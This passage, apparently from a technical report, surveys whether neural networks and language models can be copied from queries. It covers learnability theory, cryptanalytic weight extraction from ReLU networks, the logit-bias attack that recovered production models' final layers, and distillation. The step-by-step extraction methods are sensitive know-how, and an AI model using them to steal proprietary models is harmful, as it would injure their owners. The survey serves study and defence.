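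*On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* (Canetti, Kalai and Paneth, 2015) reports that Bitansky and Paneth have since settled this question, assuming that trapdoor permutations (scrambling functions that are hard to reverse without a secret key) exist. Bitansky and Paneth constructed functions with a hidden key that queries don't reveal, but that anyone can extract from a program that agrees with the function on noticeably more than half of all inputs. No efficient learner can therefore reach even 51% agreement on these functions, because anyone could extract the key from its output. The functions are contrived, but they show that the reverse argument does not depend on exact learning.

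Hofheinz, Malone-Lee and Stam, in *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes*, proved an approximate counterpart of one half of Wee's result. In their definition, the function is chosen at random, and the attacker can query it while examining the supposed obfuscation. The simulator's program must then agree with the function on all but a small fraction of inputs, which must be hard to find. Otherwise the attacker could detect the difference by comparing the two on random inputs. Any deterministic function that can be obfuscated under this definition must therefore be approximately learnable in this sense.

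The password checker passes even though the simulator produces a checker for the wrong password. The obfuscator scrambles the password with a permutation that is hard to reverse and publishes the result, while the simulator scrambles a random string. An attacker could notice the difference only by guessing the real password or reversing the permutation. The function counts as approximately learnable, but it is still worth obfuscating because the one input the simulator gets wrong is the password itself. The guarantee depends on the password being chosen at random. Hofheinz and colleagues point out that a permutation can be hard to reverse and still reveal half of the password's bits.

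### Typical inputs

A learner may also be exact on normal inputs and wrong elsewhere. Suppose the courier adds a field for a 128-bit staff code that makes delivery free. Four queries with any wrong code still reveal the price formula, which is right for every order ordinary customers will place. If the obfuscator shipped only that formula, staff would lose their free deliveries without customers noticing any change.

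The courier could instead ship the formula in plain view with an obfuscated check of the staff code. If Wee's assumption holds, this would protect the code but not the prices. It would then help against a thief who wants free deliveries, but not against a rival courier who wants the prices.

### When learning takes many queries

The simulator has to be efficient, so the proof fails if the learner needs an exponential number of queries. Between four queries and 2¹²⁸, however, the formal distinction between efficient and inefficient learning can be a poor guide. Wee considers programs that check whether an input begins with a secret string. If the secret's length grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, a learner can try every possible secret and the trivial obfuscator applies, but longer secrets require real obfuscation.

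For a secret of fixed length, whether guessing is practical depends on how long it takes. A 20-bit secret takes at most about a million guesses and a 40-bit secret about 1.1 trillion. Trying every 40-bit guess would take 35 years through a service that answers a thousand queries a second, but 18 minutes for someone with their own copy running a billion guesses a second.

The virtual black-box definition does not account for this difference. In Zhandry's version, each of the simulator's queries takes one unit of time, without the fees or limits a server can impose. An obfuscated copy can therefore fully meet the definition and still leave the owner much worse off than a server would.

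A function counts as efficiently learnable even if learning it takes n¹⁰ queries, which is 10³⁰ queries for n = 1,000. Obfuscating such a function could still be useful, even though the trivial argument formally applies to it.

Lynn and colleagues suggest that slowing attackers down might be enough. They imagine an obfuscator that turns a program of size s into one of size about sᵏ, from which attackers would need about s^(k²) steps to learn anything meaningful. With s = 1,000 and k = 3, the program would grow to about a billion gates and the attack would take about 10²⁷ steps. They knew of no such obfuscator and no proof that one is impossible.

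## Which neural networks can be learned from queries in theory

Neural networks can compute both linear price formulas, which can be learned from queries, and password checkers, which cannot. Whether a network can be learned therefore depends on the kind of network. Researchers have proved that some small networks are infeasible to copy from queries, and have found efficient algorithms for learning other kinds, including an idealised language model.

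### A network that responds to one input

Jagielski and colleagues built a small network that behaves like a password checker. Its basic part is a bump made from three ReLUs:

T(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2 × ReLU(x − (a + b)/2).

T(x) is a bump that is zero unless x lies between a and b, and it peaks halfway between them. The network applies a separate bump, scaled to a height of 1, to each of k inputs. It then adds the results, subtracts k − 1 and applies a final ReLU. If any input falls outside its interval, the bumps add up to at most k − 1 and the output is zero. The first layer needs 3k neurons.

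Suppose each input can take p values and each interval contains exactly one of them. There are pᵏ ways to place the intervals, and each gives a network that responds to a different combination of input values. A query that returns zero rules out only one of these networks, so a copier may need about pᵏ queries. A pixel in an ordinary image can take 256 values, so with k = 10 there are 256¹⁰ = 2⁸⁰ combinations to try, even though the first layer has only 30 neurons. Trying them all would take 38 million years at a billion queries a second. More computing power between queries wouldn't help, because a zero gives no other information about the network.

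The theorem covers only functional equivalence, however. As with the password checker, a copy that always outputs zero is almost always right.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights, so no efficient test exists unless P = NP. Their proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a target. Take the list 4, 9, 15, 22 and the target 26. A network with four on/off inputs, one for each number, can add up the selected numbers and output a nonzero value only if the total is 26, which here requires selecting 4 and 22. Such a network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero exactly when no selection reaches the target. An efficient equivalence test would therefore solve every subset sum problem efficiently, including those with hundreds of very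 long numbers.

This also limits the obfuscator that sorts and rescales neurons. If we could quickly compute a canonical form for every network, we could test whether two networks are equivalent by comparing their canonical forms. So unless P = NP, no efficient procedure can compute a canonical form for every network.

### Networks that compute pseudorandom functions

The bump network is easy to approximate because its output is nearly always zero, but networks that compute pseudorandom functions are hard even to approximate. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to map each input to an output, such as a single bit. Without the key, no efficient procedure can use queries to distinguish it from a function whose outputs were all chosen by coin tosses.

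Suppose a learner could query a pseudorandom function and then predict its output on new inputs 51% of the time. We could run the learner on a box that contains either that function or a table of coin tosses. With coin tosses, the learner would be right on only half of the new inputs, because the old tosses have no bearing on the new ones. We could therefore use its success rate to tell which the box contained, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, trace this argument to Valiant's 1984 work.

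The networks can be small. According to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Naor and Reingold showed that five layers of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions if certain large numbers are hard to factor. A few ReLUs can reproduce a majority gate.

These functions take bits, but a neural network accepts any real number, so a copier might learn something extra by sending 0.001 to a network built for 0s and 1s. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a construction by Daniely and Vardi, in which the network first rounds each input to a bit. A ReLU network can't jump abruptly from 0 to 1, so the rounding fails for inputs near the threshold, but another part of the network detects those inputs and forces the output to zero. A copier can then calculate the response to any real-valued query from the response to a query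 made of bits, so real-valued queries reveal nothing extra.

The two-hidden-layer result in the paper's title concerns learners that receive random examples. For learners that choose their own queries, Chen and colleagues prove hardness for networks with six hidden layers. If the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem from cryptography is hard, no efficient learner can copy all such networks with an average squared error of 1/16 or less on normally distributed inputs. For networks with one hidden layer, an efficient approximate learner exists. The bump network doesn't contradict this, because its final ReLU acts as a second hidden layer and it is trivial to approximate anyway. Chen and colleagues leave open whether networks with two to five hidden layers can be learned efficiently from queries.

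### A table of histories and continuations

Large language models have far more than six layers, so no efficient method is likely to work for every network of their size. A successful method would have to exploit something real models have in common, perhaps a pattern in how their predictions depend on the text so far.

A toy model writes weather diaries. Each diary opens with "dry", "wet" or "unknown", then gives "sun" or "rain" for each day. Every day is sunny with probability 0.9 in a dry season and 0.3 in a wet one. After "unknown", the two seasons are equally likely. The table shows the probabilities for the next two days.

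| History | sun, sun | sun, rain | rain, sun | rain, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| wet | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| unknown | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| unknown, sun | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The third row is the average of the first two. In the fourth, a sunny day makes a dry season three times as likely as a wet one, so the row is 0.75 times the first plus 0.25 times the second. Longer histories also give mixtures of the same two rows. The table therefore has rank 2, meaning that we can build every row by scaling and adding two of them. After 30 days there are over a billion possible histories, but a copier who knows the two basic rows only needs to find the right mixture for each history.

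*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an efficient algorithm can copy any model whose table has low rank. The algorithm submits a history and receives a randomly sampled continuation, much as a customer submits a prompt and receives text. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η, where S is the rank, O is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is the number of tokens in each text. With probability 1 − η, the copy is within η of the original in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of texts. With η = 0.01, for instance, the two models' chances of producing a text that mentions rain differ by at most one percentage point.

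The algorithm finds a small set of histories whose rows can be combined to produce the others, and learns how each new token changes the mixture. Small errors could grow with each token, so the algorithm corrects the mixture at every step. The theorem covers hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model that works much like the weather diary, with hidden states in place of the seasons. Liu and Moitra present this as a simplified setting and don't claim that modern language models have low rank.

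### Low rank in logits

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, first posted in 2025, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) report that real models do show a related pattern in their logits. Each row of their table is again a history h, and each column pairs a continuation f with a possible next token z. The entry is the logit of z after the model reads h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. A model has logit rank d if the table has rank at most d for every choice of histories and continuations.

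A model with logit rank d is provably equivalent to a simple machine whose memory holds d numbers. Each new token multiplies this list by a matrix, and another matrix turns the result into logits for the next token.

Even a model with logit rank 2 can be hard to learn from random samples. Suppose each text consists of 128 random bits and a final bit. The final bit usually indicates whether a secret subset of the 128 contains an odd number of 1s, but is sometimes wrong. This is the noisy parity problem, and researchers widely believe that finding the subset from random texts is infeasible. A copier who can choose the bits and see the logits can find it with only 129 queries. They start with all zeros, switch on one bit at a time and note which bits change the model's favoured answer.

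Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, therefore let the learner submit any text and receive the log probability of every possible next token. They proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can then copy any model whose logit rank is approximately low, in a sense they define. The algorithm predicts the model's logits from a small set of test continuations and checks its predictions against the model. When a prediction fails, it adds the continuation that exposed the failure to the test set and starts again. The process ends because, in a model with logit rank d, each failure reveals a direction that the earlier tests missed, and this can happen only about d times at each position in the text, ignoring logarithmic factors.

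They also tried a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. The copy had rank 4,000 and wrote readable openings, though one included the nonsensical phrase "soundly looked down the newspaper".

### How closely real models fit

Golowich and colleagues tested how well a low-rank table can approximate a real one by computing the real table's singular values, which measure how much each extra unit of rank contributes. For the open model OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536), which falls slightly faster than the threshold of i^(−1/2). When values fall faster than this threshold, each level of accuracy needs only a fixed rank, however large the table grows. With a slower decline, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. In an untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b, the values fell only as i^(−0.374),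 so the low-rank structure seems to come from training.

They also used the structure to continue a prompt by combining OLMo-1b's logits on nonsense prompts. Over 15 tokens, the resulting predictions were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's predictions. Finding the right combination required queries that included the original prompt, but the researchers expect that a different model could supply the combination.

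This is good evidence that the pattern exists, but the learning theorem requires a much closer fit. Golowich and colleagues measured the average error of a rank-d approximation to OLMo2-1b and found that it fell roughly as d^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. The theorem requires an error of 1/d^C for a sufficiently large constant C. Even with C = 1, doubling the rank would have to halve the error. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and still consider their assumption a reasonable approximation to modern models. But the theorem doesn't prove that anyone can efficiently copy OLMo2-1b, let alone a much larger model.

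### Partial logits and plain text

The learner in this theorem also sees a log probability for every token, whereas commercial services usually show only a few. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much this hides. Suppose a service gives relative scores for the K most likely tokens out of a vocabulary of V. Each hidden token could be almost impossible or nearly as likely as the last one shown. The largest total variation distance between two sets of probabilities that fit the answer is

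U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ),

where τ is the lowest score shown and Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores shown. For a small Qwen3 model with 151,936 tokens, U averaged 0.908 at K = 20, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ambiguity is much smaller if the service returns actual log probabilities, because the copier then knows the total probability of the hidden tokens. That total averaged only 0.176.

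Hiding logits did much less to protect the model's skill. Nie and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model on school maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then tried to transfer the improvement to a copy of the original. Training the copy on partial logits for the maths prompts recovered 12% of the improvement, training it on full logits recovered 56%, and training it on the trained model's written solutions recovered 96%. The logits covered only the text of the prompts, while the solutions showed the steps of the calculations. Training on full logits closed 99% of the measured gap between the copy's predictions and the trained model's, so a model can closely match another's next-token probabilities and still lack much of its skill.

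Text is a poor substitute for logits if the copier wants exact token probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples, but a single logit query reveals its probability. This matters because the owner of an obfuscated model can choose whether the shipped program returns logits or only text.

### Recovering an attention layer

Other recent work concerns the weights inside a transformer. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies a single attention head, the unit that computes how much weight to give each earlier token. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) extends exact recovery to a layer with several heads, where the learner sees only the sum of their outputs.

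Their method sends one altered token followed by m copies of another token. Compared with sending the second token alone, the output changes by

R(m) = c₁r₁/(m + r₁) + … + c_H r_H/(m + r_H),

with one term for each of the H heads. The numbers r and c depend on the head's weights. For a single head, suppose that R(1) = 2 and R(2) = 1.5. The only solution is r = 2 and c = 3. With H heads, 2H values of m separate all the terms, and repeating the process with other tokens gives enough equations to find the weights. If each token is a vector of d numbers, the whole procedure takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. For 8 heads and d = 64, that is 131,057 queries for 33,280 unknown numbers, or about four queries each.

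Kim and Kim assume that the learner can submit arbitrary vectors as tokens and receives exact outputs, but a language model service accepts only tokens from its vocabulary, and its outputs have passed through many layers. Kim and Kim extend the method to a one-layer transformer under further conditions, though this is still very different from a commercial model. The result shows that attention, unlike a pseudorandom function, isn't inherently hard to learn.

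### Worst cases and trained models

The hardness proofs rely on networks designed to hide a secret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that such theorems show that, without assumptions about the data, a broad enough class of networks includes some that encode cryptographic problems. It cautions that the theorems don't show that practical networks are unlearnable.

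There is reason to expect trained models to be easier to learn, because their owners found the weights by fitting a network to data. If a model's useful behaviour were as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, training could not have found it from examples either. A copier can get such examples by querying the finished model. This argument doesn't show that copying is affordable, since the owner may have spent far more on computing than the copier can. It also applies more to task accuracy than to fidelity, because random choices during training affect how a model handles unusual inputs, and a copier can't predict those effects from knowing the task.

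Networks that weren't contrived to be hard to learn can still be hard. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof by Das and colleagues that learning deep networks with random weights can require a number of samples exponential in their depth. The proof applies to learners that use only noisy averages over the data, which Jagielski and colleagues say includes ordinary gradient descent. It doesn't cover trained weights, however, and the OLMo measurements suggest that training makes a model's behaviour more regular.

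An owner could add a pseudorandom function that responds only to prompts beginning with a rare phrase. Like the courier's staff code, this function would prevent an exact copy but would not protect the behavior ordinary customers pay for.

No theorem settles whether frontier models can be learned from queries. Nobody has proved that any valuable skill of a trained language model is hard to learn this way, so an owner who uses obfuscation to protect such a skill relies on an unproven assumption. The results showing that some networks can be learned don't yet extend to frontier models either. The OLMo2-1b measurement used histories and continuations of at most 20 tokens, while difficult reasoning can run to thousands, and a small average error could hide a mistake at a crucial step.

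Even a much stronger version of the low-rank theorem might not give a copier a convenient model. With a rank of 4,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the equivalent simple machine would need 1.6 trillion numbers for each position in the text.

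## Experiments that recover weights from answers alone

Theory leaves open whether anyone can learn a frontier model from queries, but researchers have recovered the weights of much smaller networks using only the ability to run them. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) that their setting covers obfuscated models released to the public. Jagielski and colleagues say that extraction calls into question the value of using cryptography to protect weights. An owner considering obfuscation therefore needs to know which networks these methods work on.

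### A network with one neuron

Suppose a network has one input and one neuron:

f(x) = 2 × max(0, 3x − 6) + 1.

A copier who knows this general form, but not the numbers in it, queries the network at 0, 1, 3 and 4. The answers are 1, 1, 7 and 13. The first two lie on a flat line at 1, and the last two lie on the line 6x − 11. The lines meet at x = 2, where the neuron switches on. The copier can write down 6 × max(0, x − 2) + 1, which equals the original at every x.

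No query can show whether the 6 came from 2 times 3 or from 1 times 6. As with the cold-store model, the copier can at best recover an equivalent network.

Larger networks add a more serious difficulty. The function 6 × max(0, 2 − x) + 6x − 11 also equals the original everywhere, but its neuron is active below 2 instead of above it. In a larger network, other neurons can supply the extra term 6x, which a single neuron can't. A bend therefore shows where a neuron switches, but not which side it is active on. Researchers call this missing information the neuron's sign.

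### Four phases for one hidden layer

Jagielski and colleagues extended this idea to networks with one hidden layer. They assumed the copier could submit any numbers as inputs and receive the logits in 64-bit precision. Their method has four phases.

1. **Finding the bends.** The copier moves along a random straight line through the space of inputs. The output along it consists of straight segments, and each neuron causes one bend. To find a bend, the copier measures the slope at both ends of a stretch, calculates where the two lines would meet and queries that point. If the answer fits both lines, the stretch contains a single bend. Otherwise it contains several, and the copier has to search shorter stretches.

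2. **Recovering the weights.** At a bend, only one neuron switches. The copier takes tiny steps along one input and measures how much the slope changes. The change is the neuron's weight on that input times its outgoing weight. If the slope changes by 6 for one input and 10 for another, the two weights have sizes in the ratio 3 to 5, because the outgoing weight cancels. Moving both inputs together gives a change of 16 if the weights have the same sign and 4 if they have opposite signs.

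3. **Recovering each neuron's sign.** The copier finds an input that feeds zero to every hidden neuron, then steps in a direction that affects only one of them. A step one way changes the output and a step the other way doesn't, which shows where the neuron is active. This works if the network has more inputs than hidden neurons.

4. **Solving for the last layer.** The copier can now calculate what the hidden neurons produce for any input. The output is a weighted sum of these values, so ordinary linear equations give the remaining weights.

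Jagielski and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They used about 150,000 queries to copy a network with 12,500 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. For a network with 100,000 parameters, they used about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on two test images. Both copies took about 12 queries per parameter.

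The remaining errors came from arithmetic. About one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong, which also gave the neuron a wrong bias and so affected its behaviour on every input. Jagielski and colleagues reduced the effect of these errors by keeping the recovered weights and using training to correct the rest. This way, they reached 99.31% fidelity on a network with 400,000 parameters.

They could not extend the method to deeper networks. In a deeper network, a bend can come from any layer, and the copier controls a deep neuron's inputs only through the layers before it. Small errors in the first layer also grow with each later layer. The method would also fail against a service that returned only labels, because a label stays the same across a whole region of inputs and gives the copier no slopes to measure.

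### Recovering deeper networks

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated extraction as an attack on a cipher whose secret key is the weights. They recovered the first layer, used it to calculate what the second layer receives, and continued layer by layer. Their largest network had 100,480 parameters and one hidden layer. Extracting it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

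The deeper networks they recovered were far smaller. One with two hidden layers had 4,020 parameters and took about 370,000 (2^18.5) queries, and one with three had 1,110 parameters. The obstacle was finding the neurons' signs, which generally required trying every combination in a layer, about a million for 20 neurons and 2^256 for 256.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues avoided this search by nudging the input in a direction that strongly affected one neuron. The ReLU blocked the change from reaching the output unless the neuron was active. They used about 200 bends per neuron to average out the noise. On an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, they found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

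That classifier had 1.2 million parameters, but the recovery was only partial. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment assumed the copier already knew the sizes of the weights, and that the existing method for finding them failed in practice beyond the third layer.

Liu and colleagues identified two causes. If a neuron is inactive at every bend the copier finds in the next layer, its outgoing weight never appears in the equations, and solving them can give a wrong answer. The copier can also mistake a bend from a later layer for one in the current layer. After addressing both problems, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. The larger of these networks had about 25,000 parameters, 98% of them in the first layer. The copies' outputs were within 0.036% of the originals' on 73% of the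 input space.

### Recovering weights from labels

A copier can also find bends from labels. Suppose a service takes two inputs, x and y, and returns "above" if y is greater than the one-neuron function f(x), and "below" otherwise. At x = 3, a copier who tries y = 0, 16, 8 and 4 gets "below", "above", "above" and "below", so f(3) lies between 4 and 8. Halving the range about 30 times locates the value, 7, to within a billionth of the starting range. The copier can therefore find the same bend as before with about 30 times as many queries.

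In larger networks, the boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. A copier can find a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different labels, then follow the boundary until it bends.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind and reported that it took several hours for a network with 100,000 parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) says the same attack needs exponential time and notes that the tests used at most four neurons. Parameter counts can mislead because even a few neurons have many weights if each is connected to thousands of inputs.

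Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the 2024 polynomial-time method's tests on trained networks used internal values that a copier could not see. A later demonstration used only labels, but on an artificial network with specially arranged weights. In an earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the same three researchers showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack. Finding inputs at which such a neuron switches off becomes exponentially harder with depth, so they worked out its weights from bends in the next layer.

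Their 2026 paper reports the first full attack on trained deep networks that uses only labels. To find a neuron's sign without extra queries, they compared the directions of the boundary on the two sides of bends they had already collected. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and about 14,000 parameters. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were active on at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random noise inputs, not real images.

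The attack took about 2^32.3 queries (5.3 billion) for a network with four hidden layers and 2^36.6 (106 billion) for one with six. Through a service that answers a thousand queries a second, the first would take two months and the second more than three years. With an obfuscated copy that could answer a million a second, they would take about 90 minutes and 29 hours.

| Attack | Answers used | Hidden layers | Parameters | Result |
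|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, 2019 | logits | 1 | 100,000 | same label on 99.98% of test images |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | raw output | 1 | 100,480 | largest error about 0.00000003 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | raw output | 2 | 4,020 | largest error below a trillionth |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | raw output | 8 | about 25,000 | within 0.036% on 73% of the input space |
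| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | labels | 6 | about 14,000 | same label on at least 99.7% of random inputs |

High agreement on labels doesn't prove that a copier has found the right weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined partly recovered weights with training on labels in *Extraction meets Distillation*. On small synthetic networks, their copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. When they stopped using the original's weights to help find the signs, they got more signs wrong, but agreement stayed high. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, agreement was only 56% and 58%, even though the method used internal information unavailable to an ordinary copier.

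### Closer to the networks people use

Most of these attacks assume a fully connected ReLU network with a known architecture, running in high-precision arithmetic. Several papers from 2026 each relax one of these assumptions.

In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered the architecture of convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the layer's input, so its recovered weights are zero outside that patch. The position and shape of the nonzero weights reveal the size of the patches and the distance between them. The method works with either logits or labels.

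Numerical precision remains a problem. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery in 64-, 32- and 16-bit arithmetic. When a neuron switches, the slopes of all the network's outputs change in proportion to the same set of weights, so combining the outputs reduces rounding errors. Combining them helped most at 32 bits. Some further refinements could make the estimates worse at lower precision, because it was hard to tell whether two inputs lay on the same straight piece of the function.

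Many language models use gated units, which multiply two learned quantities and have smooth curves instead of sharp bends. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) recovered blocks of such units from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by measuring the curvature and comparing the answers to x and −x. In high-precision arithmetic, the median error was below 1% in every case. In four tests at lower precision, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of these tests recovered every stored weight exactly.

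Shi and Fu queried each block separately, which an ordinary customer can't do. Nobody knows how to work out a block's responses from the whole model's answers. An owner should therefore avoid any disguise that hides the weights but lets a user run the blocks one at a time.

### The last layer of commercial language models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, started from the other end of the network. A language model's last layer multiplies h internal numbers by a matrix W, which has a row for each token and h columns, to produce one logit for each token. Since h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the logits can't vary independently.

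Suppose h is 2 and the vocabulary is "sun", "rain", "snow" and "fog", with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The internal numbers (2, 1) give the logits 2, 1, 3 and 1, and (0, 3) gives 0, 3, 3 and −3. For any prompt, the logit for "snow" is the logit for "sun" plus the logit for "rain", and the logit for "fog" is the logit for "sun" minus the logit for "rain". Every other list of four logits is therefore a weighted sum of these two lists, so the copier can infer that h is 2.

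For a real model, the copier collects the logits for more than h random prompts and computes the singular values of the resulting table. In the open model Pythia-1.4B, these dropped sharply at about the 2,048th value, which matches the model's width. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G. Queries can't determine G because, just as 2 times 3 and 1 times 6 both give 6, the earlier layers could produce their outputs in different coordinates, with W changed to match, and the logits would stay the same.

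Commercial services didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. A large bias could push any token into the top five. Suppose that with a bias of 10, a token has a log probability of −1 and an unbiased reference token has −8. Subtracting the bias from −1 gives −11, so the first token's true logit is 3 below the reference token's. Each query gave four logits this way.

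With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of its ada model for $4 and of its babbage model for $12, up to the unknown matrix. The models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. Carlini and colleagues also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used the same property to estimate gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096.

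OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Using biases and log probabilities together had made the attack about ten times cheaper, so one suggested defence was to forbid the combination. However, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still described OpenAI's interface as offering biases and the log probability of the most likely token. A customer could raise a token's bias until that token became the most likely, then calculate its original log probability.

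An obfuscated model that returns logits exposes its last layer, however well the code is hidden. This could also help the owner, because Finlayson and colleagues showed that one full set of logits can identify the model that produced it, and obfuscation wouldn't remove this fingerprint.

### How far this is from a frontier model

The last layer is a small part of a language model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which Carlini and colleagues tested their method with full logits, it contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. They saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, and no immediate practical use for the last layer alone.

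They also explained why the attacks on ReLU networks don't work on language models. Language models accept tokens, so a copier can't make the tiny input changes needed to measure slopes. These models also contain attention and other components that those attacks can't handle, often use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, and return answers with limited precision.

The networks in these experiments are also far smaller than leading models. The largest in the table has about 100,000 parameters. Toner put the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, and a three-terabyte file with two bytes per weight holds 1.5 trillion weights, 15 million times as many. Even if the number of queries grew only in proportion to size, the 2020 attack's rate of about 30 queries per parameter would mean running a very large model some 44 trillion times.

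A small ReLU classifier on a phone is much closer to the networks in the table. If an obfuscated copy accepts arbitrary high-precision inputs and returns its raw scores, a copier may be able to recover usable weights without looking at the code. The model's owner could make this much harder by accepting only ordinary 8-bit pixels and returning only labels.

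## Experiments that copy a model by training on its answers

Training a student model on a teacher's answers works even when the teacher is far too large for the methods that recover weights, though the student won't be an exact copy. How good the student gets depends heavily on how good it was before this training, so many of these experiments are easy to misread.

### From prompts to a trained student

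The copier first chooses prompts. The student model learns mainly about what the prompts cover, so the copier can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to use and how many, as the think tank CNAS (2026) notes. The copier then collects the teacher model's outputs, throws out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest.

Filtering is easiest when somebody already knows the right answers. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) used questions from maths, science and medical datasets with known answers. When the teacher, the open model Qwen3.5-397B, got a question wrong, they asked it again. They kept only correct solutions, 283,335 in total. The model solved 99.0% of the problems in an easy arithmetic set but only 68.2% of those in a set of graduate-level science questions.

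This kind of filter favours task accuracy over fidelity, because it removes the teacher's mistakes from the training data.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The student attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This stage can run without the teacher, so the improvement can come entirely from the student's own attempts and the developer's computing power.

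Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes some real pipelines in which a commercial model writes only the first batch of data. That batch trains a small specialised model, which then produces much more data for another purpose. This makes it hard to tell how much the commercial model contributed to the final result.

### Training on text and training on probabilities

Let x be a prompt and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the teacher's output. The student gives each token v a probability q(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) of coming next, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. Training on text minimises

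L_text = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

The loss is small when the student gives high probabilities to the tokens that the teacher actually wrote. If the service also returns the teacher's probabilities p, the copier can instead minimise

L_full = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) log q(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where the second sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose that at one position the teacher gives "sun", "rain" and "snow" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the teacher writes "sun", the text loss at this position is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Training raises the student's probability for "sun", but the copier can't tell that the teacher gave "rain" a higher probability than "snow". The full loss is 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.89. Its lowest possible value is about 0.80, which the student reaches only by matching all three teacher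 probabilities.

The two losses have the same target. The teacher writes "sun" 70% of the time, "rain" 20% and "snow" 10%, so the text loss also averages 0.89 over many samples, but text gives a much noisier estimate. Estimating the probability of "rain" to within about 0.01 would take roughly 1,600 samples from this one position.

In practice, the student learns from many similar positions rather than from 1,600 samples of the same one. For teaching a skill, the choice of text can matter more than detailed information about each token. This is why the student in Nie and colleagues' experiment learned more maths from written solutions than from full logits on the prompts.

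The loss can also be a poor guide to the student's ability. Griot and colleagues trained a student with 9 billion parameters on answers alone and on full solutions. Training on answers alone gave a lower final loss (0.289 against 0.314) but far worse test results. A short answer contains less to predict, so a low loss doesn't show that the student can work the answer out.

### Early students were poor copies

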